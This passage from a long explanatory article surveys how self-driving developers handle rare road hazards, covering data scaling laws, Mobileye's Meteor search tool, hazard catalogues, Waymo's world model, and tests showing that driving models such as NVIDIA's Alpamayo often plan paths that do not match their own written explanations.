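| 0.1 (Mobileye's example) | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 10⁴⁰ times |

Even with the larger exponents, nobody could collect enough data to reduce the error by a factor of 10,000. But none of these studies measured crashes. Zheng and colleagues measured the distance between a planned path and a human driver's path. That distance could shrink slowly while crashes become much rarer, or shrink quickly while crashes hardly decline. The figure of 10⁴⁰ therefore illustrates how power laws behave, but it is a poor forecast of how much data safe driving would need.

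A companion article, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), offers an explanation for the slow progress. A neural network learns by making a small adjustment after each example. In ordinary traffic, a driver often has several acceptable choices, such as merging now or a moment later, but a recording shows only one. These scenes therefore keep causing small random adjustments, even in a network that already handles them well.

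Random pushes partly cancel, so after T examples their total grows only like √T. A rare hazard that makes up a share p of the data pushes the network in a consistent direction, but only about p × T times. If d is the number of dimensions in the input, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly:

signal / noise ≈ p × √(T × d)

To learn the hazard, the network needs a ratio of about 1 or more, so T must be at least about 1/(d × p²). A hazard ten times rarer needs 100 times as much data. A long-list hazard, 1,000 times rarer than a short-list one, would need a million times as much. One possible remedy is to make the hazard more common in the training data. By the same formula, making it ten times more common cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

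Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive this for a network with one hidden layer and an invented data set in which a coin flip decides the answer to 90% of the examples. To get from single hazards to a scaling law, they assume that the probability of the i-th most common hazard is proportional to i^(−β), which gives α = (β − 1)/(2β). With this formula, α is 0.1 when β is 1.25 and 0.25 when β is 2. They do not measure β in driving data, so the match with 0.1 shows only that their explanation is possible.

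Their other objection is that training works by reducing average error, so it does little to correct failures in rare scenes. A system could fail every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist facing oncoming traffic, and its average error would barely change.

### What happens when researchers add driving data

Zheng and colleagues, several of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, trained a model on up to 4 million recorded driving demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. In open-loop tests, which score a single plan, error fell steadily as they added data. In closed-loop simulation, where each plan changes what happens next, the safety score rose quickly at first, but its growth slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

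The closed-loop test had only 100 scenes and a different setup, which may explain part of the contrast. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Baniodeh and colleagues found closer agreement between the two kinds of test in a 2025 study.

Zheng and colleagues then kept the total at 2 million demonstrations but included more examples of two scenario types that the model handled badly. Doubling those examples cut the open-loop error in the two scenarios by 10% to 17%, and quadrupling them cut it by 23% to 33%. Under the researchers' power law, doubling the whole data set would cut average error by 12%, and quadrupling it would cut it by 23%. Adding a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples helped in these scenarios about as much as adding millions of unselected ones would help on average.

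This is the best evidence for Mobileye's approach, even though it comes from another company's system. But judging by their labels, the two scenarios involved moving between main roads and side roads, which is very different from an emergency.

Zheng and colleagues also report that larger data sets helped the model combine familiar elements to handle new scenes and manoeuvres. If that ability extends to emergencies, many of Koopman's combinations would no longer be separate hazards.

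Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and found that larger models improved faster once the data set was large. About 92% of that driving was lane keeping, which suggests that ordinary recording captures little else.

### How Meteor works

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want to separate finding failures from fixing them. Instead of reducing the average error over all driving, they would reduce the error in the worst scenario:

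minimise over θ the maximum over s of (average error of θ on examples of s)

Here θ is the driving model's settings, and s is a scenario that somebody could name, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". Averaging within each scenario matters because a single recording may contain a mislabelled object or a camera fault, and training on the worst individual recordings would mostly teach the model those errors.

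An in-house tool called Meteor looks for the worst scenarios. It works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model describes each clip in about 120 words, scores it for such things as visibility and rarity, and records the weather and road layout. Meteor can then search millions of hours of driving by text, by score or by visual similarity.
2. Meteor examines a case that the driving model got wrong and proposes a cause. In Mobileye's example, the model seems to need to see a head, torso and legs before it gives enough weight to a pedestrian.
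3. Meteor writes searches that should find more cases with the same cause, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
4. It runs the driving model on the most informative results. If the error is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the proposed cause. Otherwise it treats the original failure as bad luck.
5. The accepted examples go into training.

When there are too few recordings, a simulator called Genario generates more. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), it can repeat a scene with different obstacles, in different positions, and in darkness, rain or snow. In 2022, Mobileye could already search about 200 petabytes of driving data by text, so the main advance is that Meteor selects what to search for.

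### Whether Meteor shortens the list

Mobileye is describing its own product, and it has reported no error rates from before and after training with Meteor. It shows examples of scenes Meteor found, including pedestrians spilling out of a bus, loose rubbish and an aeroplane on the road. These are evidence that Meteor can find rare scenes, but Mobileye has not shown that cars trained on them drive better. A useful test would hold back some examples of each scenario from training, compare the model's closed-loop driving before and after training, and check that it had not become worse at anything else.

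Meteor can probably find weaknesses that no engineer suspected, because nobody has to think of a case, such as pedestrians with hidden legs, before Meteor can find it. But it starts from a recorded scene and needs similar scenes to confirm the cause. Mobileye says it does not pursue "black swan" events, meaning combinations of rare conditions that are unlikely to recur.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail "enumerable", while Koopman calls the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes. Both could be right if a very large number of events can be grouped into far fewer classes. Suppose the 100,000 types in the long-list world fall into 1,000 classes of 100 types each. Each class would then occur once per 100 million miles on average, and a fleet would encounter about 93% of the classes at least once in 270 million miles.

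If a fix for one type worked for its whole class, the average distance between hazards would rise from 100,000 miles to about 1.5 million, but if each fix worked for only half of the class, it would rise to about 187,000. The improvement therefore depends heavily on how well the driving model generalises within a class, and Mobileye has published no measurement of this.

Meteor's published diagnoses also concern failures to see or understand something. Better recognition might have helped Waymo's cars with closed lanes, but not with the floodwater in April 2026, which their software had already detected.

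### Catalogues of recorded hazards

*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) describes a way to list hazards before a fleet encounters them, by combining things found on or near roads with words for what could go wrong. Pairing "exploding" with "manhole" gives a real hazard, though it sounds far-fetched. New York's fire department received nearly 4,000 dispatches for manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018.

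Czarnecki also searches videos from dashcams, phones and street cameras, which are useful for finding rare events because people tend to share them when something strange has happened.

The catalogue contains 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. About 100 of the conditions came from the initial word combinations, which GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped to generate, and the rest came from the recordings. An expert working with two language models therefore missed most of these hazards at first, which supports Koopman's doubts about thinking of every hazard in advance.

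On the other hand, 347 is much closer to 100 than to 100,000. But many entries are broad enough to cover countless events, and Czarnecki warns that the catalogue is incomplete and does not show how often each hazard occurs.

Combining words can produce a hazard that nobody had in mind, as long as both words are already on the lists. The lists include "colliding," and applying it to other road users gives the situation that Cruise's software failed to anticipate in San Francisco. Recordings can also add a hazard that nobody imagined, but someone has to film it first.

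### Waymo's long-tail data set

Companies can also search their own driving logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo data set of 4,021 difficult clips for testing end-to-end driving models. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, automatic filters kept 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers reduced that to 0.03%.

The filters sort scenes into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists and debris, with one for scenes that fit nowhere else. Waymo also uses its parent company's Gemini model to search for unusual objects. These methods can find a scene that nobody predicted, but only if a car has recorded it and a filter or search picks it out. In 6.4 million miles, the chance that a given hazard appears at least once is about 47% if it is from the short list and about 0.06% if it is from the long list.

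Motional, another driverless-car developer, has made a similar data set. Kannan (2026) reports in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that the set contains 105 hours chosen from 10,000, or about 1% of the driving. This share is some 35 times Waymo's, so the two companies evidently define the long tail differently.

Xu and colleagues note that a car might reasonably go partly off the road in an emergency, but *NAVSIM*'s formula penalizes this heavily, a problem that affected the fallen cyclist example. WOD-E2E instead has human raters choose three possible trajectories for each scene and score them from 0 to 10. A model's plan that stays close to a rated trajectory earns that trajectory's score, and the score falls quickly with distance, to a minimum of 4.

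But this can penalise a third option that the raters never considered. An existing model generates up to 64 trajectories, software narrows them to about a dozen, and the raters choose their three from those. If a driving model finds a better escape that is a lane's width away from all three, it will usually get the minimum score. The test is also open-loop, so it cannot show whether the escape would have worked.

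A model that reasons in words before planning had the highest published score that Xu and colleagues discuss, 7.99. Two other models of that kind scored 7.56 and 7.74, slightly below the best model that did not reason in words.

### Generated hazards

Developers can simulate a rare event without first recording it on the road. Waymo (2026) describes a world model, a network that generates a scene and updates it as the car moves. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge range of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant. Waymo's model generates lidar data as well as camera images.

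Engineers control the model by writing text, placing roads and other road users, or changing what the car does. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that shows the scene as Waymo's sensors would record it, so videos like those in Czarnecki's catalogue could become tests. Other researchers edit obstacles into scenes, as in the test ReactBench-AD.

Engineers can replay a real emergency and change the car's actions to see what would have happened if it had slowed earlier or steered elsewhere, which is especially useful for studying third options. The result is only as accurate as the model's physics and its predictions of how other people would react. Waymo has not reported how closely its cars' behaviour in generated scenes matches their behaviour in equivalent real ones.

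In 2018 Koopman objected that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". A world model weakens that objection slightly, because it fills in details no engineer specified, and software could combine objects and road layouts at random. But most of the results would be harmless or impossible, and somebody would still have to recognise the dangerous ones. Koopman now expects generated data to help with some combinations but not to be enough, because the models that produce it also learn from statistics.

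Simulating a hazard also does not guarantee that a car will handle it well. Waymo's examples of simulated scenes from February 2026 include a flooded residential street. Two months later, one of its cars drove into floodwater on a faster road.

### Slowing down for something odd

Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. Something seemed wrong, so he slowed down instead of driving between them, and avoided snagging a cable leash that he couldn't see. The dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against the leash.

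A driving system that could do the same would not need an entry for dogs on cable leashes. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman wrote that cars need a way to detect surprises. This is hard because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar scenes, and a detector sensitive enough to notice them will also raise false alarms.

False alarms would matter less if the response were gentle. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm every 100 miles, while real hazards occur once per 100,000 miles. The car slows down unnecessarily about 1,000 times for each real hazard. If each slowdown adds two seconds to the trip, the total delay is about 33 minutes over 100,000 miles. A thousand emergency stops would be much more dangerous. In Tempe, Uber's car could have avoided hitting Elaine Herzberg with fairly gentle braking if it had begun to brake when its software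 first had trouble identifying her.

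## Alpamayo and driving models that reason in words

Koopman slowed down for the dog in the road because he knew enough about dogs and people to sense that something was wrong. Some developers hope to give cars similar knowledge by building the driving system around a language model, which has learned about dogs, leashes and roadworks from material mostly unrelated to driving. Such a model might work out what to do in a scene it never trained on.

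The resulting design, a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and outputs a path, sometimes after writing a short explanation of what the car should do. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a family of these models called Alpamayo. NVIDIA argues that a car must reason about cause and effect to handle rare situations. Its first paper on the family, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), argues that a model can use text to explore alternative outcomes before acting. If that works, the model could look for a third option in words before choosing a path.

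### From camera images to a sentence

Alpamayo-R1 uses data from the last two seconds of driving. In NVIDIA's experiments, the data came from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's own motion. The model turns each image into tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process much as it processes words. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, each covering a 28-by-28-pixel square.

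The tokens go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers to teach it physical common sense. Only about 25,000 of these concerned driving, and NVIDIA later added another 100,000 driving examples. Most of the model's knowledge therefore comes from outside driving, and it would need that knowledge to handle unfamiliar scenes.

Cosmos-Reason then writes a sentence or two that link something in the scene to a driving decision. NVIDIA calls this a Chain of Causation. At one construction site, the finished model wrote that the car was nudging right to avoid barriers. An earlier version had overlooked the barriers and described ordinary driving.

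NVIDIA trained the model to do this with 700,000 video segments and matching explanations. Explanations in older data sets often contained vague advice or referred to events that had not happened yet. NVIDIA's annotators therefore watch only the two seconds before a decision when they list its possible causes. They then watch the next six seconds and record what the driver did. Models such as GPT-5 label most of the segments in a similar way, but NVIDIA considers it essential to have people verify about a tenth.

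Annotators choose each decision from a fixed list of 15, seven about speed and eight about steering. The list includes pulling over and briefly crossing a lane line to get round a blockage, but not reversing or driving onto a verge. Annotators also discard segments that show illegal or unsafe driving, which may remove some examples of justified rule-breaking. The language model could still suggest such actions from its general knowledge, but it was probably trained on few driving examples of them.

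### From the sentence to a path

The car's controls come from the action generator, a network separate from the language model. It produces 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. Simple equations of motion convert these controls into a path.

The action generator uses a method called flow matching. During training, it receives a mixture of the controls a that a human driver used and random noise ε:

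a_t = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the human driver's controls. The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to those controls. On the road, it starts from new noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction it predicts:

new controls = old controls + δ × predicted direction

With δ = 0.2, the generator finishes a plan in five steps. It can produce several paths for the same scene because different starting noise can lead to different plans.

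At each step, the generator uses the language model's stored results for the images, the car's past motion and the written explanation. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how every layer of the generator can access all of these results. The generator can therefore plan a path directly from the images, and the design doesn't force that path to follow the explanation.

### Three stages of training

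NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 in three stages:

1. Cosmos-Reason learned to output driving controls, and NVIDIA added the action generator.
2. The model learned to imitate the explanations in the Chain of Causation data, together with the human drivers' paths.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model made several attempts at each scene, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The score in the last stage had three parts. A larger reasoning model graded each explanation from 0 to 5. A set of rules gave 1 point if the behaviour described matched the path in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. A formula penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

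NVIDIA added these rewards one at a time to a small version of the model:

| Training | Grade for explanations | Match between words and path | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With a reward for matching as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
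| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for good explanations, the explanations improved but matched its path less closely. A model can evidently learn to write well about driving without driving the way it describes. Adding a reward for matching corrected this, at least as measured by the same rules NVIDIA used in training.

### How much the reasoning helped

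To measure the benefit of reasoning, NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a baseline trained on the same driving that output only a path. On hard cases, the average distance between the human driver's path and the nearest of six predicted paths fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, which NVIDIA reports as a 12% improvement. A car on the road has to pick one of the six without knowing which is nearest.

NVIDIA also ran both models in closed-loop simulation on 75 difficult scenes. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, or from about 13 scenes to 8. The share with a close encounter fell from 4% to 3%, or from about 3 scenes to 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

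The average distance between such incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. But when NVIDIA left out close encounters that were not the car's fault, the results were nearly equal, at 0.86 kilometres for the baseline and 0.87 for Alpamayo-R1.

Writing the explanation adds little delay. On a powerful graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path, including 70 to write 40 tokens of reasoning, while the baseline took 29. A car at 50 km/h travels about one metre in the extra 70 milliseconds. That would rarely decide the outcome of an emergency, so it matters more whether the explanation improves the path.

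### Versions 1.5 and 2

The R1 model that NVIDIA released to the public had not been through reinforcement learning, according to Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model, more training data and reinforcement learning meant to make the planned path match the model's stated reasoning, according to Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *VLADriveBench*.

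NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super on 5 August 2026, according to DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving*. The model has 34 billion parameters, up from 10 billion in version 1.5, and can use up to seven cameras. Besides a path and an explanation, it can output a short label for its decision, such as "yield", and answer questions about the scene. It is too large to run in a car, and The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* describes it as a teacher model that developers can use to train smaller models for in-car chips.

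On NVIDIA's own tests, the larger model was only slightly better. The average distance to the nearest of six paths fell from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. In closed-loop simulation on 913 scenes, its score rose from 1.37 to 1.50, but the margins of error overlap.

### A test on a thousand unusual scenes

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo and other models on a new data set, KITScenes LongTail. The group, led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, recorded the data set's 1,000 nine-second scenes in south-west Germany over two years. Each model receives all or part of a scene's first four seconds, along with an instruction such as "turn right", and plans the last five.

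The scenes include accidents, road closures, construction zones, snow and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The researchers also count all night driving as long-tail because it makes up only about 12% of an older, widely used data set, and they include ordinary junctions to test whether models follow instructions. The results therefore concern unusual driving in general, not only emergencies.

Each planned path receives a score according to which reference path it most resembles:

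| Closest reference | Highest score |
|---|---|
| The expert driver's path | 10 |
| The expert's manoeuvre about 20% too fast or too slow | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| No close match | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without a crash | 1 |
| A crash | 0 |

Jerky or winding paths can lose up to two points, and a path that only partly resembles a good reference also scores lower. These scores correlate with closed-loop simulation results more strongly than distance from the expert's path does, but the coefficient is only 0.59.

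Like WOD-E2E, the test can undervalue a third option. A swerve onto an empty verge could score 1, and a good escape path that no annotator had drawn would score at most 3.5.

The reasoning models generally did better than three older models that do not reason in words, which averaged between 2.74 and 3.52. Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 4.69 and Alpamayo 2 averaged 5.06. Two other reasoning models scored lower: OneVL scored 3.91, and AutoVLA scored 3.13, below two of the older models. Even Alpamayo 2's average is closer to the score for ignoring the instruction than to the score for driving like the expert.

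### One closed lane, from image to path

Wagner and colleagues also checked whether each model's path matched its words. In one example, the camera image shows the right side of the car's lane closed ahead. The model writes that it will therefore slow down and steer slightly left, but the path it outputs continues straight at the same speed.

To compare the two plans, the researchers built a simple controller that converts stated commands into a path. Below 60 km/h, it translates "decelerate slightly" into braking at about 1.3 metres per second squared and "steer slightly left" into moving 0.98 metres left.

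Suppose the car is 1.9 metres wide and is travelling at 50 km/h in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, and a barrier blocks the rightmost 1.2 metres. With these invented dimensions, the two plans lead to very different results:

| After three seconds | Following the words | Following the model's path |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 36 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Distance covered | 36 m | 42 m |
| Movement to the left | 0.98 m | None |
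| Position relative to the barrier | Clears it by 0.58 m | Overlaps it by 0.4 m |

The words describe a rule-breaking third option, since the car would cross the lane line on its left by 18 centimetres. If the next lane is empty, crossing the line is clearly better than hitting the barrier.

The coherence measure compares the stated actions in each scene with the path, checking one speed action and one steering action for the first three seconds and another of each for the last two. A small language model converts each stated action into a list of numbers and finds the closest of ten standard commands, such as "accelerate slightly" or "steer straight". Fixed thresholds determine which of the same commands match the path. At low speed, for example, moving between 0.5 and 1.5 metres sideways counts as steering slightly.

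In the closed-lane example, neither action matches in the first three seconds. If both matched in the last two seconds, the scene would score 2 out of 4. It would count as full agreement only if all four matched.

### How often the words and the path disagree

Full agreement was uncommon in all ten reasoning models. The table's share of disagreements leaves out ties, and its last column gives the average score when the researchers' controller drove according to the words.

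| Model | Full agreement | Disagreements in which the words scored higher | Score of the model's own path | Score when following the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 38% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 46% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 80% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 86% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 76% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 68% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
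| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 80% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 61% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 68% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 85% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

The first four models are built for driving, the next three for robots and other physical tasks, and the last three for general use. The general-purpose models were also often inconsistent when they reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

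Full agreement is a strict standard because all four actions in a scene must match. OneVL matched 77% of individual actions, but all four in only 39% of scenes. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions. It may also be at a disadvantage because NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo family to explain one decision briefly, not to forecast two separate periods. Vague wording explains only part of the gap. When the researchers accepted either of the two closest commands as a match, Alpamayo 2's figure rose only to 67%.

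In eight of the ten models, following the model's words led to better driving than following the path it produced. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason well but have a poor action generator. The closed-lane example fits that conclusion, but part of the improvement may come from the controller rather than from better decisions. The controller always produces a smooth path that a car can follow, whereas the robotics and general-purpose models had to write out 25 pairs of coordinates, and some of them copied the car's past path.

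The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions. They were the best planners in the test, and their own paths usually scored higher than the ones the controller produced from their stated decisions. This doesn't prove their stated decisions were bad, because the controller loses a lot of detail. When the researchers reduced the expert driver's own path to the same commands and ran those through the controller, the resulting path scored only 5.93 out of 10. A correct decision to steer slightly left can still score badly if the scene needed a shift of 0.6 metres and the controller moved the car 0.98.

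### Removing and scrambling the explanation

To test whether the explanation affected the path, Wagner and colleagues hid it from Alpamayo's action generator. The average score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 for version 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for version 2. When other models skipped their reasoning, AutoVLA also improved slightly and OneVL got slightly worse.

They also scrambled Alpamayo's explanations by raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a language model choose less likely words more often. One explanation began with "Slow for the" and then turned into fragments of code and characters from several alphabets. The paths got worse, but the agreement between the explanations and the paths fell much more. The models could still see the road, and presumably planned mostly from that.

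Alpamayo's advantage over older models therefore doesn't seem to depend on the sentence it writes while driving. It could come from a larger network or broader training data. Training on written explanations may also have made the language model better at picking out the relevant parts of an image, even if the action generator doesn't use the sentence. That would explain how NVIDIA's model could improve on a path-only baseline in training and perform no worse when researchers hid its words.

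### Changing what the explanation tells the car

Rather than hiding the explanation, Manalu and colleagues replaced the stated decision with a clear but wrong one. For example, they changed nudging left to nudging right, then measured how much farther the path moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. For Alpamayo 1.5, this extra shift averaged 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28-metre shift when they blanked the cameras. The images matter more, but 0.64 metres would be enough to miss the barrier in the closed-lane example.

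Manalu and colleagues also looked at scenes in which the model's unedited explanation mentioned going left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from a different data set. The test may misjudge small movements, because a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still finish to the right of its original heading. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions.

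In another test, the researchers digitally removed the object the model had given as the reason for its maneuver. Alpamayo 1.5 had described a stopped truck on the left of the lane and a nudge to the right. With the truck gone, it described a vehicle entering from the right and a nudge to the left, but its path hardly changed.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber's self-driving research group found a stronger effect in a simulator. When they edited Alpamayo 1.5's explanation to mention a car in the way, though the road was empty, the simulated car travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. The same kind of edit had a much weaker effect on R1, which suggests that the later training did link the path more closely to the words.

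They then put a real obstacle in the simulated road and replaced the car's explanation with a false one, that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car had always stopped when it used its own explanations, but with the false one it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped every time for another car blocking the lane, so the words seem to matter most when the obstacle is harder to see.

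Nguyen and colleagues warn that their simulator does not look like the real roads in Alpamayo's training data. This difference probably made the model rely less on its cameras and more on the text. Their figures are best read as upper limits, but they show that the action generator can respond to the meaning of a sentence.

The same may not be true of every model. Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words of an explanation that had made a model called ORION slow down, and the model still slowed by almost the same amount. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

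### When the car does not take the option it names

If a model writes that it should steer around a closed lane but then drives straight into the barrier, it had the knowledge it needed, and the option was lost when the action generator produced the path. Of the five places where a driving system can lose an option, this one comes after seeing and understanding. A larger language model would not necessarily help, because it might only describe the way out more accurately without changing the path.

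The mismatch also makes the explanation weaker evidence after a crash. NVIDIA presents these explanations as a way to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. An investigator could learn from the closed-lane sentence that the model had recognised the closure, but not why the car went straight. A sensible explanation accompanying a good manoeuvre is also weak evidence, because the model might have chosen the same path without the explanation.

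One remedy is to make the car do what its words say, as Wagner and colleagues' controller does, but that controller's commands suit ordinary driving. Below 60 km/h, its strongest braking is 3 metres per second squared, so a car at 50 km/h would need about 32 metres to stop, instead of 12 with full braking. An emergency version would need commands for full braking and for braking while steering. Making the car follow its words would also make any mistake in them more dangerous, as happened with the false "road is clear" explanations in the simulator.

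A developer could instead treat disagreement between the model's words and its path as a warning, and slow the car. Under the strict measure, Alpamayo 2 would raise a warning in 86% of the test scenes, far too often to be useful. A narrower rule could react only when the model writes that the car should stop or steer around something and the path does neither. This rule would have caught the closed-lane case, but it would miss any escape that appeared in neither the model's words nor its path.

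## ReactBench-AD, a test with obstacles placed in the car's path

Wagner and colleagues tested Alpamayo on unusual driving in general, while *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, November 2026) tested six driving models in emergencies. It inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into recordings of real driving, directly in the car's path, and compared what each model planned with and without the obstacle.

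### Up to two seconds of warning

Each recording shows where the driver went. The researchers place one of three obstacles at the point the car's front bumper reached 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later: a standing pedestrian, a stationary car, or a pedestrian who walks across the road and gets there at the same moment as the car. A car that drives as recorded will hit the obstacle.

Software adds the object and a faint shadow to each camera image that would show it, including those from the preceding moments. It leaves all other pixels unchanged, so any change in a model's plan must come from the object.

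The test uses 3,228 scenes from *NAVSIM* and 1,045 from NVIDIA's public driving data, with the car travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. At a steady speed v, an object τ seconds ahead is vτ away, so the braking needed to stop in time is:

a = v² / (2vτ) = v / (2τ)

With two seconds of warning, even a car at 40 km/h can stop in time by braking at only 2.8 metres per second squared, about a third of full braking on a dry road. With half a second, it would have to brake at 11.1 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can supply. Theodoridis and colleagues calculated that with half a second of warning, full braking could not prevent the collision in 22% of the *NAVSIM* scenes and 28% of the NVIDIA scenes, but that it always could with more warning.

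At these speeds, braking also takes less room than steering 2 metres aside, so braking is usually the best response. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could find a way round an obstacle at higher speeds.

A plan counts as safe if the car causes no collision in the first four seconds and, in the *NAVSIM* scenes, stays on the drivable area. Some plans miss the object by luck, so the researchers also score the plan that the model made without seeing it:

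safety gain = share of safe plans with the object in view − share of safe plans without it

They score both sets of plans against the object. A model that ignores it has a gain of zero.

### Most plans barely changed

Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, which build on video-generating networks instead of language models. Their developers hope that learning to predict video also teaches a model how a traffic scene will unfold.

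The table gives the safety gain in percentage points with two seconds of warning, the easiest condition.

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | *NAVSIM* | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | *NAVSIM* | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | *NAVSIM* | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
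| AutoVLA | *NAVSIM* | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | *NAVSIM* | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | *NAVSIM* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The highest share of safe plans was 38%, for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian in the NVIDIA scenes. With one second of warning, its gain fell to 5 points.

The last four models in the table hardly reacted. When AutoVLA could see a crossing pedestrian, 35% of its plans moved by an average of less than 5 centimetres. These four also hit the object at nearly the same speed as if they had not seen it, while Alpamayo 1.5 reduced its average contact speed by up to 10 km/h.

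The Alpamayo models did worse in the *NAVSIM* scenes partly because those scenes lack some of the camera views they expect.

The drivable-area rule penalises even a swerve onto an empty verge, but the test seems to have missed few third options because of it. When the researchers counted only collisions with the added object, Alpamayo 1.5's gain for standing pedestrians in the *NAVSIM* scenes rose only from 17.6 to 20.4 points.

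### Whether the models noticed the objects

A model might fail to react to a computer-drawn pedestrian because it looks fake. A standard object detector found 99.3% of the added objects, so they were at least recognisable. The researchers also took 308 unedited images of real, nearly stationary vehicles ahead and gave three of the models an inflated speed for their own car. None produced a safe plan with one second of warning or less, and with two seconds only 23% to 29% of their plans were safe.

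*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse and erased real pedestrians from recorded images. It tested six models, including Alpamayo 1.5 and AutoVLA, and counted a response as avoidance only if making the pedestrian visible moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. In 787 cases, the plan made with the pedestrian erased came within a metre of that person's position. Making the pedestrian visible led to avoidance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%).

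When a pedestrian was in the way, the Alpamayo models' explanations usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but their planned paths did not slow the car enough. The two models recognised standing pedestrians about equally often, but by the end of the four seconds, Alpamayo 1.5's planned speed was 13 km/h lower than without the pedestrian, and Alpamayo 2's was only 8 km/h lower.

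The models did less well with stationary cars. Alpamayo 1.5 described the added car as stationary in 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Their output often mentioned keeping a distance from the car instead, perhaps because most vehicles ahead in their training data were moving.

### Swapping the explanations

To test whether the explanations affected braking, Theodoridis and colleagues swapped them between the original and edited versions of each scene. For example, a model might receive a scene with an empty road and the explanation that it must yield to a pedestrian, or a scene with the pedestrian and the explanation for an empty road.

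A model planned more safely when it saw the object than when it only received a warning about it. The correct explanation also helped when the object was in view. Wagner and colleagues had found that hiding the explanation slightly improved Alpamayo's scores, so explanations may matter more when the car has to stop.

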